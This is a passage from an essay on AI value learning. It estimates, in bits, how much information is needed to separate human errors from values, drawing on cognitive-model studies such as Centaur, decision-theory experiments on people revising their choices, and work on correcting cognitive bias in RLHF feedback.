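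Completeness also varies a great deal between tasks, so a short formula can capture nearly all of the pattern in one kind of decision and miss most of it in another. In simple games, a model with one parameter for how many steps ahead players reason was 97 per cent complete when one move was clearly the best reply to random play, but 68 per cent complete in two other sets of games. A model of how people try to write down random sequences was 14 per cent complete. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, collected over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 games and found that a deep neural network predicted the decisions better than the leading theories did.

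### Centaur

The largest attempt to cover many tasks with one model is Centaur, presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). Binz, Akata and colleagues built it from Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They trained it on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text, with 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. They left Llama's own parameters unchanged and trained a much smaller set of added parameters, called adapters.

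Centaur needed about 0.63 bits per response for participants who were not in its training data. Llama without Centaur's extra training needed 0.84, and standard cognitive models designed for the particular tasks needed 0.81. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment.

As a two-part code, though, Centaur is very inefficient. Its adapters contain about 105 million parameters at 16 bits each, or 1.7 billion bits. But it saves less than 2 million bits compared with the cognitive models when encoding the roughly 9.7 million choices in the training data.

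A prequential estimate is far smaller. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen models on Psych-101, the largest with 14 billion parameters. They also trained models on a sixteenth, an eighth, a quarter and half of the data and tested how well each predicted new participants. From their results for the largest model, we can estimate how many bits it would take to code the training data in five blocks, predicting each block with a model trained on all the earlier ones. The table shows how many more bits this takes than coding all the data with the fully trained model.

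| Block of choices | Training before this block | Excess bits per choice | Total excess bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sixteenth | None on Psych-101 | 0.199 | 121,000 |
| Second sixteenth | One sixteenth | 0.066 | 40,000 |
| Next eighth | One eighth | 0.043 | 52,000 |
| Next quarter | One quarter | 0.025 | 59,000 |
| Last half | One half | 0.012 | 56,000 |

The total is about 330,000 bits, or roughly 2,000 per experiment, which is the length of a 250-character paragraph at 8 bits per character. The estimate is rough because it applies an average over 38 tasks to every choice. It also leaves out the language model, which had learned a great deal about people from text before it was given any of these experiments. In the earlier notation, that model is a further source z.

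Model size barely mattered for predicting new participants in familiar experiments. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur if its adapters were large enough. On 18 experiments outside Psych-101, however, larger models did clearly better, and the scores of eight comparable models differed by 0.35 bits per response, compared with 0.04 on familiar experiments. Only three of the fourteen models trained on Psych-101 beat a 14-billion-parameter language model that wasn't. More participants of the same kind would add little to the description of human choice, but new kinds of decision might keep adding to it.

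Critics object to calling Centaur a model of cognition. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that it leads towards a unified model of behaviour that leaves out cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines Centaur on a task that psychologists use to study planning, and concludes that it relies on producing humanlike output and that it departs from the constraints in theories of human learning. These criticisms count against inferring a planner from Centaur's internal workings, but not against using Centaur to estimate the length of a policy, since any program that predicts the choices will do for that.

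A different criticism is that Centaur may exploit shortcuts. Oh and Gobet describe two studies, each of four experiments, in which Centaur kept most of its accuracy when researchers removed the task instructions or left only the participant's past choices. If a model only predicts that people will repeat their past choices, we learn little from it about how they respond to a new situation. Oh and Gobet tested their own smaller models on 27 experiments by replacing the details of the options and outcomes with generic placeholders. This removed about 76 per cent of what the models had learned and made their predictions worse than chance, so those models did depend on what the participants saw.

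The comparison with cognitive models also favours Centaur because Binz and colleagues gave each cognitive model a single set of parameters for all participants. Centaur's input includes a participant's earlier choices, so its predictions can adapt to that person. Part of its advantage may come from describing individuals better, and a cognitive model with individual parameters might recover some of it.

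### What everyone shares and what each person adds

Differences between people account for much of what simple models miss. In the lottery data, even the best single prediction for everyone left 63 per cent of the naive error, largely because the students valued the same lottery differently. When Peterson and colleagues adjusted their mixture of theories to each participant, its average error was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for prospect theory adjusted the same way.

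Li, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, fitted very small networks to individual animals and people, who repeatedly chose between options whose chances of reward changed without warning. A recurrent network keeps a running memory of past choices and rewards, and the fitted networks often had only one to four units of memory. These networks beat more than thirty classical models at predicting animals' choices. For three human tasks, the best networks had 5 to 20 units, though even those with 2 to 4 units beat every classical model with the same number of memory variables.

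Even networks with one or two units have 40 to 80 parameters, while the classical models have 2 to 10. For one person who makes 200 binary choices, the formula above gives a penalty of about 153 bits for a 40-parameter network and 19 for a 5-parameter classical model. To make up the difference, the network has to encode the choices in an average of 0.67 fewer bits each. With 3,000 choices, it needs only 0.07 fewer. Li and colleagues consider penalties based on parameter counts unsuitable for their networks and tested the networks on unseen choices instead, but they found a similar pattern, with the networks needing 500 to 3,000 choices from each subject to overtake the classical models.

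Sharing information between subjects can reduce the data needed to model each one's choices. In one study, a large "teacher" network learned from all the subjects, representing each with a short list of numbers, and a small network then learned to copy the teacher's predictions for one subject. In one task with mice, this cut the data needed from 3,000 choices to about 350. The teacher had already learned what the mice had in common, so it needed each mouse's own choices only to learn how that mouse differed from the others.

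The description of a whole population can also be divided into a part that everyone shares and a part for each person. Participants in Psych-101 made an average of about 178 choices each, and with that much data, five individual parameters would take about 19 bits per person. That comes to 1.1 million bits for all 60,092 people, over three times the estimated 330,000 bits that the large model learned from the whole collection. A machine that serves one person would need only the shared part and that person's 19 bits.

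A whole life contains much more individual detail than a psychology experiment. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?*, an online essay, cites a 1986 estimate by the psychologist Thomas Landauer that people retain about 1.4 billion bits over 70 years. He based it on tests of how much people remember from reading and looking at pictures. The essay contrasts this with an estimate that recording a brain's neurons and connections would take 8,000 terabytes, or 6.4 × 10¹⁶ bits. It also argues that many traits are correlated, so a kilobyte of well-chosen measurements could predict a lot about someone. Whichever estimate is closest to the truth, most of this detail is already in the policy.

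### Short programs that reproduce choices

Large models can help researchers find small ones. Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which people chose between two products after reading four expert ratings of each. A language model generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert. The researchers turned this into a formula. On a measure that penalises poor predictions and extra parameters, where lower is better, the formula scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5.

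They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula didn't. In all of them, people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. Replacing the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies brought the score to 71.7, so a one-line formula matched Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter model, on this task.

Several groups have automated this kind of search. In *Toward an automated science of the mind*, Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026) describe GeCCo, which uses a language model to write cognitive models as short Python functions and revise them according to how well they predict. Oh and Gobet report that GeCCo's models matched or beat both Centaur and the best hand-written models. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) add a step that removes redundant parameters,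 and their models did about as well as specialised ones on three tasks. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) makes description length an explicit goal by looking for the smallest program that takes the same actions as the agent.

The most direct measurement of the description length of errors comes from visual puzzles. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) used ARC puzzles, in which people see a few pairs of coloured grids, work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, the researchers gave a language model a program for the correct rule and asked it to change a few lines. They kept only the altered programs that produced exactly that wrong answer.

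This worked for 49 per cent of 7,402 wrong attempts, after excluding answers that looked like slips in filling in the grid. The programs were an average of 2.84 line edits away from the correct one. Suppose the correct program has 20 lines and each edit replaces one of them with one of a thousand alternatives. Describing one edit then takes about 14 bits, and describing three takes about 43. Listing the colours of a 10 × 10 grid with ten possible colours would take 332 bits.

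The errors also tended to be simpler than the correct solutions. On the 400 puzzles with hand-written solutions, the programs for wrong answers were 19 per cent shorter than the correct programs. The same procedure applied to correct answers shortened the programs by only 5 per cent.

So about half of these errors have short descriptions for someone who already knows the right answer. The other half may need longer descriptions, or the search may have missed short ones. But the puzzle's designer decided which answer was right and therefore which answers were mistakes, and even in this setting that judgement is sometimes doubtful. In an estimated 1.7 per cent of the attempts that the programs reproduced, the person's rule fitted every example in the puzzle and differed from the designer's only on the new grid.

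### What prediction leaves open

All these figures describe behaviour in narrow tasks. Most participants were choosing between gambles, pressing buttons for small rewards or solving puzzles, and none were choosing a career or deciding whether to forgive a friend. If other parts of life need their own models, a complete policy could be much longer than anything measured here.

The figures also can't show which part of a choice model is error, since every decomposition of the same policy gets the same predictive score. For example, Peterson and colleagues' mixture includes a curve that exaggerates small probabilities. A person who treats a 1 per cent chance as if it were 5 per cent may be misjudging the odds or may enjoy having something to hope for. The curve has the same shape and description length in either case. The error model for these gambles can be small if the curve has few parameters,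 but someone still has to decide whether the curve belongs in the planner or the reward function.

A short rule for separating errors from values would be to treat the standard theory as the ideal and every departure from it as an error. This rule can fail even for rodents. Li and colleagues found that some rats and mice became indifferent between two options after an unexpected route led to a reward, whereas the classical models predicted a stronger preference for one of them. Animals that showed this pattern more strongly did better at the task, so a system that corrected it might have made them worse off.

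Finding a more accurate mechanism doesn't settle the question either. Jagadish and colleagues warn that automated searches can produce different programs that behave the same way, and LeGris and colleagues found a median of two distinct programs for each wrong grid they could reproduce. Jagadish and colleagues suggest requiring programs to predict brain recordings as well as choices. This could show which program a person's brain resembles, but not which of its steps the person would want a machine to copy.

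The problem is clearest in moral choices. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) models how people decide which of two patients should get a kidney. Its models first simplify each fact about the patients and then combine the results. People use different rules, so the models learned a separate set for each person. They predicted choices at least as accurately as earlier models. One simplification that people reported in interviews was to consider only whether a patient had any dependents, not how many.

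That rule takes one line of code, but it could be a shortcut to save effort or a considered view that having more children shouldn't give anyone a stronger claim. A machine acting on the person's values should give a patient with four children a stronger claim than a patient with one if the rule is a shortcut, but treat them alike if it is a considered view.

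## Evidence from asking people about their own mistakes

We could ask the person choosing between two kidney patients whether ignoring the number of dependents is a shortcut or a considered view. If she says she should have counted them, her answer is an error label, a human judgement that a choice was a mistake. Her policy already includes this answer, and a rule for looking up such answers can be a few hundred characters long. The rule is useful only if the answers are good, and most of the evidence on whether they are comes from asking people about gambles.

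### Savage's second thoughts

In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais put two choices to Leonard Savage, a founder of the standard theory of rational choice. In the best-known version of the problem, a draw from 100 numbered tickets determines the prize.

| Ticket drawn | First choice, safe option | First choice, risky option | Second choice, safe option | Second choice, risky option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
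| 1 | $1 million | Nothing | $1 million | Nothing |
| 2 to 11 | $1 million | $5 million | $1 million | $5 million |
| 12 to 100 | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing | Nothing |

Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the risky option in the second. But the two choices differ only in the bottom row, where both options within each choice pay the same. Under Savage's "sure-thing principle", tickets like these shouldn't affect a decision, so a person should play safe both times or take the risk both times. Savage broke his own principle, then changed his mind after thinking about it. He later wrote that he had "corrected an error", but Allais thought there had been no error.

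Slovic and Tversky (1974) tested whether ordinary people would side with Savage, who defended the independence principle, or Allais, who rejected it. They gave 29 people an argument against their initial choice and asked them to choose again. Most often, people still broke the principle, but the sample was small and the gambles were imaginary.

A later experiment with real money had 147 participants, 60 of whom broke the principle at first. After reading Savage's argument, 32 of the 60 switched to following it. The other 87 read Allais's argument, and 33 of them stopped following the principle. The number of people breaking it therefore rose only from 60 to 61, although 65 people had switched.

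This is a problem for a rule that labels a choice as an error if the person would change it after hearing the case against it, because the rule would label choices on both sides as errors. Letting everyone hear both arguments would add only a sentence to the rule, but the experiment doesn't show whether people would then settle on an answer or agree with whichever argument they heard last.

Experimenters in the 1970s also asked people for the reasons behind their choices and drew conclusions about rationality from what they said. Mongin (2019) calls this work forgotten and recommends it to decision theorists today. The reasons people give could help distinguish someone who values certainty from someone who has misread the odds, though somebody still has to decide which reasons are good.

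### Endorsing a rule and breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 participants, mostly students, about six rules before showing them any gambles. Under one of these rules, transitivity, someone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C. For each rule, participants decided whether to have it applied to a later choice or to make that choice themselves, and the decision could affect how much they were paid. On average, about 85 per cent chose the rule. Only about 10 per cent accepted rules that prescribed the opposite, which suggests that participants weren't just agreeing to everything.

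The participants then chose among gambles that the researchers had picked because people often break the rules on them. People who had endorsed a rule broke it 30 per cent of the time, and those who had not endorsed it broke it 24 per cent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Finally, the participants saw each conflict between a rule they had endorsed and their own choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or change neither.

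| What people did about a conflict | Standard rules (468 conflicts) | Opposite rules (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule and kept their choices | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict standing | 37% | 33% |
| Made some other change | 3% | 11% |

When people resolved a conflict between their choices and a standard rule by changing only one of the two, they changed their choices 79 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the opposite rules.

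Listing the outcomes of the 468 conflicts would take about 1.6 bits per conflict, or about 740 bits in total. A machine that had the participants' policies would need only an instruction to stage the confrontation and record the result.

That instruction does not clearly settle how to classify the 37 per cent of conflicts that people left unresolved. Some people may have left conflicts unresolved because they were tired. In a version of the experiment where keeping a choice for oneself cost $1, people endorsed more rules and so faced more conflicts. The share they left unresolved rose from 33 per cent at the first opportunity to revise to 65 per cent at the last.

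In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) used concrete choices instead of abstract rules. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments and presented the same investment in several ways, for example as a two-stage gamble and as a single gamble with the same overall odds. If a student's choices differed between versions, the computer showed both answers and asked whether it made sense to choose the same thing each time. The student could then change either answer, both or neither.

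Of these students, 237 repeated the whole exercise two to four weeks later. Between the start and the end, their rate of inconsistent answers fell from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent, and their rate of circular preferences from 38.1 to 5.3 per cent. When the computer asked about pairs of answers, they revised 46.0 per cent of the inconsistent pairs but only 1.9 per cent of the consistent ones. This rules out a general habit of changing answers on request, but some students may still have taken the question as a hint that consistency was expected.

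One inconsistency didn't decline, even after students had repeated chances to reconsider. They still chose differently when they could see opportunities that were no longer open to them. Perhaps they really do care about what might have been.

Benjamin and colleagues also estimated that random variation in choices fell by 70 per cent after people reconsidered them, while average willingness to take risks showed no clear change. The estimates of that average are noisy, but reconsidering seems mainly to have removed random mistakes, which are less of a problem for a value learner than systematic ones.

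### How the question changes the answer

Two studies from 2026 make the 79 per cent figure look less general. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the original data one rule at a time and found that, for only two of the six rules, people were reliably more willing to revise their choices to fit the rule than to fit its opposite. The two were transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A when C is unavailable.

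The original researchers had found something similar in a follow-up with 500 people online. It tested a rule, closely related to Savage's principle, that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble shouldn't change which one a person prefers. People changed their choices to fit this rule in 31 per cent of conflicts, the same rate at which they changed them to fit the opposite rule.

Bayle and colleagues also ran a new experiment with 451 people that tested only the rule about irrelevant alternatives. Of the participants, 78 per cent endorsed the rule and 51 per cent endorsed its opposite, so at least 29 per cent endorsed both. People who had endorsed and broken the standard rule left most of their violations uncorrected, but they corrected an average of 21 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for the opposite rule.

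A person who does not resolve a conflict between a choice and a rule may reject the rule, or may not understand how it applies. Bayle and colleagues consider both explanations and suggest that people struggle to recognise violations of rules about gambles within gambles. The problem of separating errors from values therefore recurs, because the same answer can reflect either a second-order preference or a mistake about one.

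The online follow-up suggests that people who quickly agree with a rule haven't always thought it through. Among people with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection, 36 per cent changed their choices to fit the standard rule and 17 per cent dropped the rule. Among those with above-average scores, 27 per cent changed their choices and 30 per cent dropped the rule. People who changed their choices first clicked after 28 seconds, and those who dropped the rule first clicked after 41 seconds.

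Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the earlier design favoured the rules. Absurd alternatives might make ordinary rules look better, and stating a rule abstractly doesn't show why anyone would break it. They therefore left out the opposite rules and used gambles that gave people a reason to break the ordinary ones. They also let participants revise all their decisions, whether or not there was a conflict.

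In one of their problems, the first gamble has a 62 per cent chance of paying at least €9, and the second has a 58 per cent chance. Both have a 20 per cent chance of paying the top prize of €30. The first gamble is better under any theory based only on each gamble's odds and prizes. But in one draw out of five, the second pays €30 and the first pays nothing. Someone who would hate to learn that they had missed out on €30 might sensibly choose the second.

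Herweg and colleagues studied how 237 people dealt with four rules, which gives 948 combinations of person and rule. In 240 of these, the person broke the rule and then either accepted it and corrected their choices or rejected it and kept breaking it. People rejected the rule in about 70 per cent of these cases and treated the violation as a mistake in only 30 per cent.

This is less of a reversal than it seems, because the earlier study counted only people who had already endorsed the rule. The gambles, instructions and revision procedure also differed, and neither experiment shows how much each difference mattered.

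The choice of design, like the choice of judge, adds very little to the length of a rule if a single design gives acceptable answers everywhere. We can't tell from these experiments whether such a design exists, because they cover only a few rules about gambles.

### Extra options and wrong answers

Other evidence against self-reports also has to be divided into evidence that there are more ways of asking and evidence that people answer wrongly.

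The order of questions matters mostly because it adds options. Ten questions can come in about 3.6 million orders, so specifying one takes about 22 bits. If two orders produce conflicting answers, the person can't fully agree with both, but we can't tell from the conflict which answer is wrong. The person may even have no settled view, in which case either answer could belong to an acceptable decomposition.

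Cultures explain behaviour differently, which also adds options, but specifying which of 200 countries' judgement to follow takes less than 8 bits. Sometimes the disagreement is about a fact. For example, one group might say a man lied because he is dishonest, and another that his job forced him to. His policy includes what he would have said in a different job, so it can help settle the disagreement. But it doesn't determine whether a lie told under pressure is an error, so the choice of culture might matter for that question.

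People tend to notice bias in others more readily than in themselves, which is called the "bias blind spot". This suggests that people who judge their own choices will label too few of them as errors, however carefully someone specifies the question.

Showing people their choices side by side may help, because they don't have to detect the bias on their own. A machine with the chocolate bidder's complete policy could work out what the bidder would say if shown both the bid made after a high number and the bid made after a low one.

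Asking a friend might also help, but this brings in the friend's own policy and biases, and the friend may know little about what the choice meant to the person who made it. Any remaining wrong answers add many bits only if they follow no pattern.

### Regret, emotions and self-descriptions

People often label their own errors unprompted. Someone who says "Why didn't I stop to think?" is complaining about a decision, not just an outcome as in "I wish it hadn't rained." Armstrong's *Normative assumptions* treats "stated regret is accurate" as one assumption that can separate errors from values, and considers extending it to emotions and to the stories people tell about themselves.

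Believing what people say about their own mistakes is an assumption, because behaviour can't confirm it. Suppose a man shouts at his brother and apologises the next day. In the greedy decomposition, he wanted to shout, then wanted to apologise, and did both perfectly. To classify the shouting as an error, a machine has to treat the apology as better evidence of his values than the shouting.

Training the machine to recognise lies doesn't remove the assumption, because people would have to label the examples of honest and dishonest statements. Armstrong points out that this is just asking humans again. If people label their own statements, the machine still relies on their word. If others label them, it relies on some people's biases to assess the biases of others.

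An instruction to treat stated regret as evidence of a mistake would fit in one sentence, but it could give wrong answers. Suppose someone takes the better of the two gambles described above, the one with a 62 per cent chance of at least €9. One time in five, they will win nothing and learn that the other gamble would have paid €30. If they then say they chose badly, a machine following the instruction will label a sound decision as an error. Counting only regret about the decision, and not about its outcome, would solve this if people reliably separated the two, but they can easily mistake bad luck for bad judgement.

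Emotions are another clue to whether a behavior is a bias. Armstrong imagines three versions of an anchoring experiment. In the first, the buyer hears a random number before making an offer. In the second, the seller insults or compliments the buyer instead. In the third, the seller does the same and the exchange is broadcast to the world. Even if the buyer's offer changed by the same amount each time, Armstrong would call the first change a bias, the second somewhere in between, and the third perfectly rational.

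He thinks people judge this way because they see themselves as having a few complex emotions, such as shame and joy, rather than many small preferences. An isolated liking for prices near random numbers doesn't fit that view of themselves, so people classify it as a quirk they could lose without becoming someone else. If people generally draw the line this way, a description of the main emotions might settle a very large number of cases.

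Armstrong proposes that people first identify the emotions and self-descriptions that matter to them and train a machine to recognise these. The machine would then use them to interpret people's answers. If the training takes 10,000 yes-or-no labels, the labels contain at most 10,000 bits, provided the machine can find the examples by itself. Armstrong acknowledges that the labels are still human answers, and that people's accounts of themselves are inconsistent and incomplete. Different cultures would resolve the inconsistencies differently, so the labels would also reflect a choice about whose account to use.

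### Comparing what people do with what they approve of

A proposal that arose in discussion of Armstrong's work uses what people do and what they approve of as two separate sources of evidence. The idea is that the same values and beliefs affect both, while some biases affect only one. Comparing the two should expose those biases.

We can write this as a pair of sums. Let V be what an option is really worth to someone, c a bias that affects both actions and approval, a a bias in actions alone and e a bias in approval alone:

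action score = V + c + a

approval score = V + c + e

Suppose a drink is worth 2 to a man. Advertising makes him overrate it by 3, whether he is drinking it or thinking about it. Craving adds 5 when he acts, and guilt subtracts 1 when he is asked whether he approves. His action score is 10 and his approval score is 4.

A machine that sees only these scores learns that a − e = 6, so at least one of them contains an error. It can't tell how much of the difference comes from craving and how much from guilt. If it assumes that approval is the better guide, it removes the craving and values the drink at 4, which is closer than 10 to the true value of 2 but still too high. The effect of advertising cancels out when the machine subtracts one score from the other, so the comparison can't reveal it.

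The comparison also fails if people's values, rather than a bias, differ between what they do and what they say they approve of. Someone might enjoy drinking and say they disapprove only because their family is listening. Trusting approval over action is therefore another normative assumption, though a short one. The person who made the proposal accepts that a machine would still need some labels and suggests that it might need fewer, though how many fewer is an empirical question.

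The revision experiments show how much people's approval of a rule can differ from their choices. In Herweg and colleagues' study, people who had endorsed a rule broke it in 41 per cent of cases, and people who hadn't broke it in 39 per cent. For irrelevant alternatives, Bayle and colleagues found rates of 18 and 19 per cent. An observer can therefore learn something from people's approval of a rule that they could hardly learn from a record of gambles. A complete policy already contains both the approvals and the gambles, so the machine needs extra bits only to decide what to do when they conflict.

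### People whom the default doesn't move

Economists who study welfare have a way of using people's choices without asking whether those choices were mistakes. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, start with "frames", features of a decision that affect what people choose but not what they want. An example is the default option, which people get if they do nothing. The method has four main assumptions:

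- The frame doesn't change what anyone prefers.
- Chance decides which frame each person sees.
- Anyone who would choose the same option under every frame prefers that option.
- The frame pulls everyone it affects in the same direction.

These assumptions take about 225 characters, or 1,800 bits, to state, plus the bits needed to specify which features are frames. The first and third assumptions are normative. An experimenter can ensure the second holds, and the fourth is a claim about behaviour that a complete policy would settle.

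Suppose an internet company asks customers for permission to use their data. When the default is to refuse, 40 per cent give permission. When the default is to give permission, 65 per cent give it and 35 per cent refuse. By the fourth assumption, anyone who goes against one default would have made the same choice under the other. The consistent customers therefore make up 40 + 35 = 75 per cent of all customers, and 40/75, or about 53 per cent, of them want to give permission.

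The other 25 per cent go along with the default, so their choices don't show what they want. The share of all customers who want to give permission is between 40 per cent, if none of this group do, and 65 per cent, if all of them do. Without the fourth assumption, the range widens to between 5 and 100 per cent.

To narrow the range, an analyst can assume that people who follow the default want the same things as consistent people of, say, similar age and education. This assumption may be wrong. In data on a workplace pension, Goldin and Reck found that employees' sensitivity to the default was strongly related to whether they wanted to enrol.

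They also suggest making some people easier to sway, for example by having them memorise a ten-digit number before they choose. If this lowered the share giving permission from 40 to 30 per cent under the first default and raised it from 65 to 70 per cent under the second, the consistent group would fall from 75 to 60 per cent of customers. The 15 per cent who dropped out would consist of 10 per cent of all customers who wanted to give permission and 5 per cent who didn't. So two-thirds of these more easily swayed customers would want to give permission, compared with half of those who remained consistent.

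These estimates are for groups, but a machine that serves one person needs information about what that person wants. Given her whole policy, it could identify which of her choices depend on how the options are framed. If a quarter of 10,000 two-way decisions did, it would need at most 2,500 more bits to specify which option she wants in each, and fewer if her other choices or her own second thoughts were a good guide.

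A bias that operates under every observed frame is harder to find. Suppose someone can have €80 now or €100 later and takes the €80 whichever option is the default. Under the method, this counts as a preference for the €80. But she might wait for the €100 if both payments were a year further away. Goldin and Reck point out that observing her choices at both distances could reveal her impatience. It wouldn't show whether the impatience is an error, since an economist could judge her welfare by her short-term view or her long-term one. Specifying which view to use takes a single bit if the same view is right for every decision about time.

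## Evidence from language models trained on human writing

Anyone who decides which view of time should count, or which second thoughts to trust, is labelling errors for a machine. Armstrong's optimistic and pessimistic scenarios from 2020 differ over how much a system might learn from a few such labels. In the optimistic scenario in *Learning human preferences*, people tell the system that anchoring in a certain experiment is a bias, that people are at least weakly rational, and that they often overlook options they have never seen before. With these few labels, the system knows roughly what a preference is and can learn the rest from psychology papers, Wikipedia and novels, allowing for lies, metaphors and exaggeration.

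Armstrong suggested an instruction to read a collection of psychology research and take it as roughly true. That instruction is a very short version of this key, at about 80 characters, or 640 bits.

In the pessimistic scenario, biases differ too much for a few labelled examples to help. Anchoring is close to a taste, as in the chocolate auction. Hindsight bias (the feeling, after an event, that one knew it would happen), racial bias and the illusion of control seem quite different from anchoring and from each other. The brain also reuses its parts, as when the moral preference for purity draws on disgust. A system might then sort the labelled examples correctly but make large mistakes elsewhere, and each correction would improve it only a little.

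More reading wouldn't necessarily help, because the system has to understand people before it can use what they write. Armstrong's example is a line attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than war as war is worse than peace. A sensible reader asks whether Herodotus really wrote it, what he had lived through and how much people have changed since. Answering these questions takes some knowledge of what preferences and biases are like. Without it, a system could treat a psychology paper as just another human action, perhaps by a perfectly rational person who wanted to type exactly those words. Armstrong argues that a more intelligent system would have the same problem, because better reasoning wouldn't supply the missing information.

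Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including psychology, so researchers can now test parts of both scenarios.

### Giving less weight to suspect choices

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing the optimistic scenario. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way of training chatbots. People compare two answers to the same question, a "reward model" learns to score the preferred answers higher, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score well.

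The standard method assumes that someone prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(r₁ − r₂))),

where r₁ and r₂ are the true values of the answers and β is the person's rationality. When one answer is better by 2 units, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 cuts the chance of picking it from 88 to 55 per cent. A choice made at a low β therefore says little about which answer is better. Developers usually use the same β for every comparison, which treats all errors as random noise.

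Horter and colleagues instead had a language model estimate the probability, D, that a bias had influenced each choice. They then set

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. If k is 10 and θ is 0.5, a choice with a D of 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with a D of 0.9 gets 0.02.

D depends on both the question and the answer the person chose. In a famous problem, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many choose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Someone who avoids this error gets a high β, so the reward model can still learn from questions that mislead most people.

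The researchers used two sets of multiple-choice questions. One has 205 questions on eight biases. The other, CogBias, has about 29,000 questions on 29 biases, after the researchers removed stereotyping. For each question, they paired a correct answer with a biased one, then simulated people who usually preferred the biased answer. The table shows how often the trained model gave the correct answer on CogBias. Before any of this training, the model did so 42.4 per cent of the time.

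| Simulated choices that favour the biased answer | Correct with β fixed at 1 | Correct with adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 in 4 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 in 6 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Changing the fixed β to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 didn't help, because the biased choices still outnumbered the others. With the illustrative values above, three biased choices at 0.02 together have much less influence than one correct choice at 0.98. On the smaller set, the adjusted method gave 49.2 per cent correct answers, compared with 9 to 10 per cent for fixed values. It also beat the untrained model by 8.3 points, but with only 21 test questions that lead could be due to chance.

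The judge didn't have to be perfect, and on CogBias it picked out the biased answer in 82.2 per cent of pairs. When the researchers added noise until its accuracy fell to 57 per cent, its correct judgements still shifted β by more, on average, than its mistakes did, though they didn't train a new model on the recalculated values. The results by type of bias are more informative. For the 21 biases on which the judge was more than 85 per cent accurate, the method raised the share of correct answers by over 80 points compared with a fixed β. For the four on which it was less than 55 per cent accurate, the gain was at most one point.

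CogBias used a small language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, as its judge, and on some biases the judge tended to call the correct answer the biased one. The researchers labelled 20 examples of each bias and reversed the judge's scores for the biases where it made this mistake. They used the 580 labels only to decide whether to reverse the scores for each of the 29 biases, which takes 29 bits. Recording k and θ might take another 20. The judge's instructions and the program that uses its scores would probably add thousands of bits.

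This result partly fits both scenarios. Each kind of bias needed its own labels, as in the pessimistic scenario, but the labels supplied only one bit per kind. The correction also required knowing which bias a question was about, which the dataset lists but ordinary human feedback doesn't.

The test was also easy because the people who wrote the questions had already decided which answers were errors. None of the simulated people had an unusual but sincere preference that looked like a bias. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's explicitly stated preferences risks paternalism. They reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

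That reply depends on psychologists knowing which departures from a standard theory are mistakes. This is hard to tell for sunk-cost reasoning, one of the biases in the smaller dataset. Someone who finishes a dull evening course because she has paid for it may be wasting her time, or she may value finishing what she starts. In either case, if the judge is confident that she is biased, her choice will have almost no influence on the reward model.

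### Finding errors outside a quiz

News articles are a harder test than questions written to show a particular bias. In *BAIT*, Fettach and De Bie (2026) asked six recent language models to find passages in 50 articles that could trigger any of nine biases in a reader. They scored the models on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. The table gives the range of scores across the six models, and the last column compares two trained human annotators with each other.

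| Task | No examples | Ten annotated articles | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say which biases an article could trigger | 0.45–0.62 | 0.64–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Find the passages responsible | 0.06–0.15 | 0.17–0.22 | 0.50 |

The ten annotated articles contain about 120 marked passages. Giving the start and end of a passage in a 750-word article takes about 18 bits, and naming one of nine biases takes about 3, so the annotations amount to roughly 2,500 bits. The annotations nearly closed the gap with humans on the first task, but a large gap remained on the second.

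The models seemed to rely on superficial signs. They marked authority bias in an average of 30 articles, compared with 19 in the final human annotations. Under the annotators' codebook, citing an expert counts as authority bias only if the expert's credentials take the place of evidence. Yet in an article with no triggers, every model marked a sentence that merely credited a fact to a public health agency.

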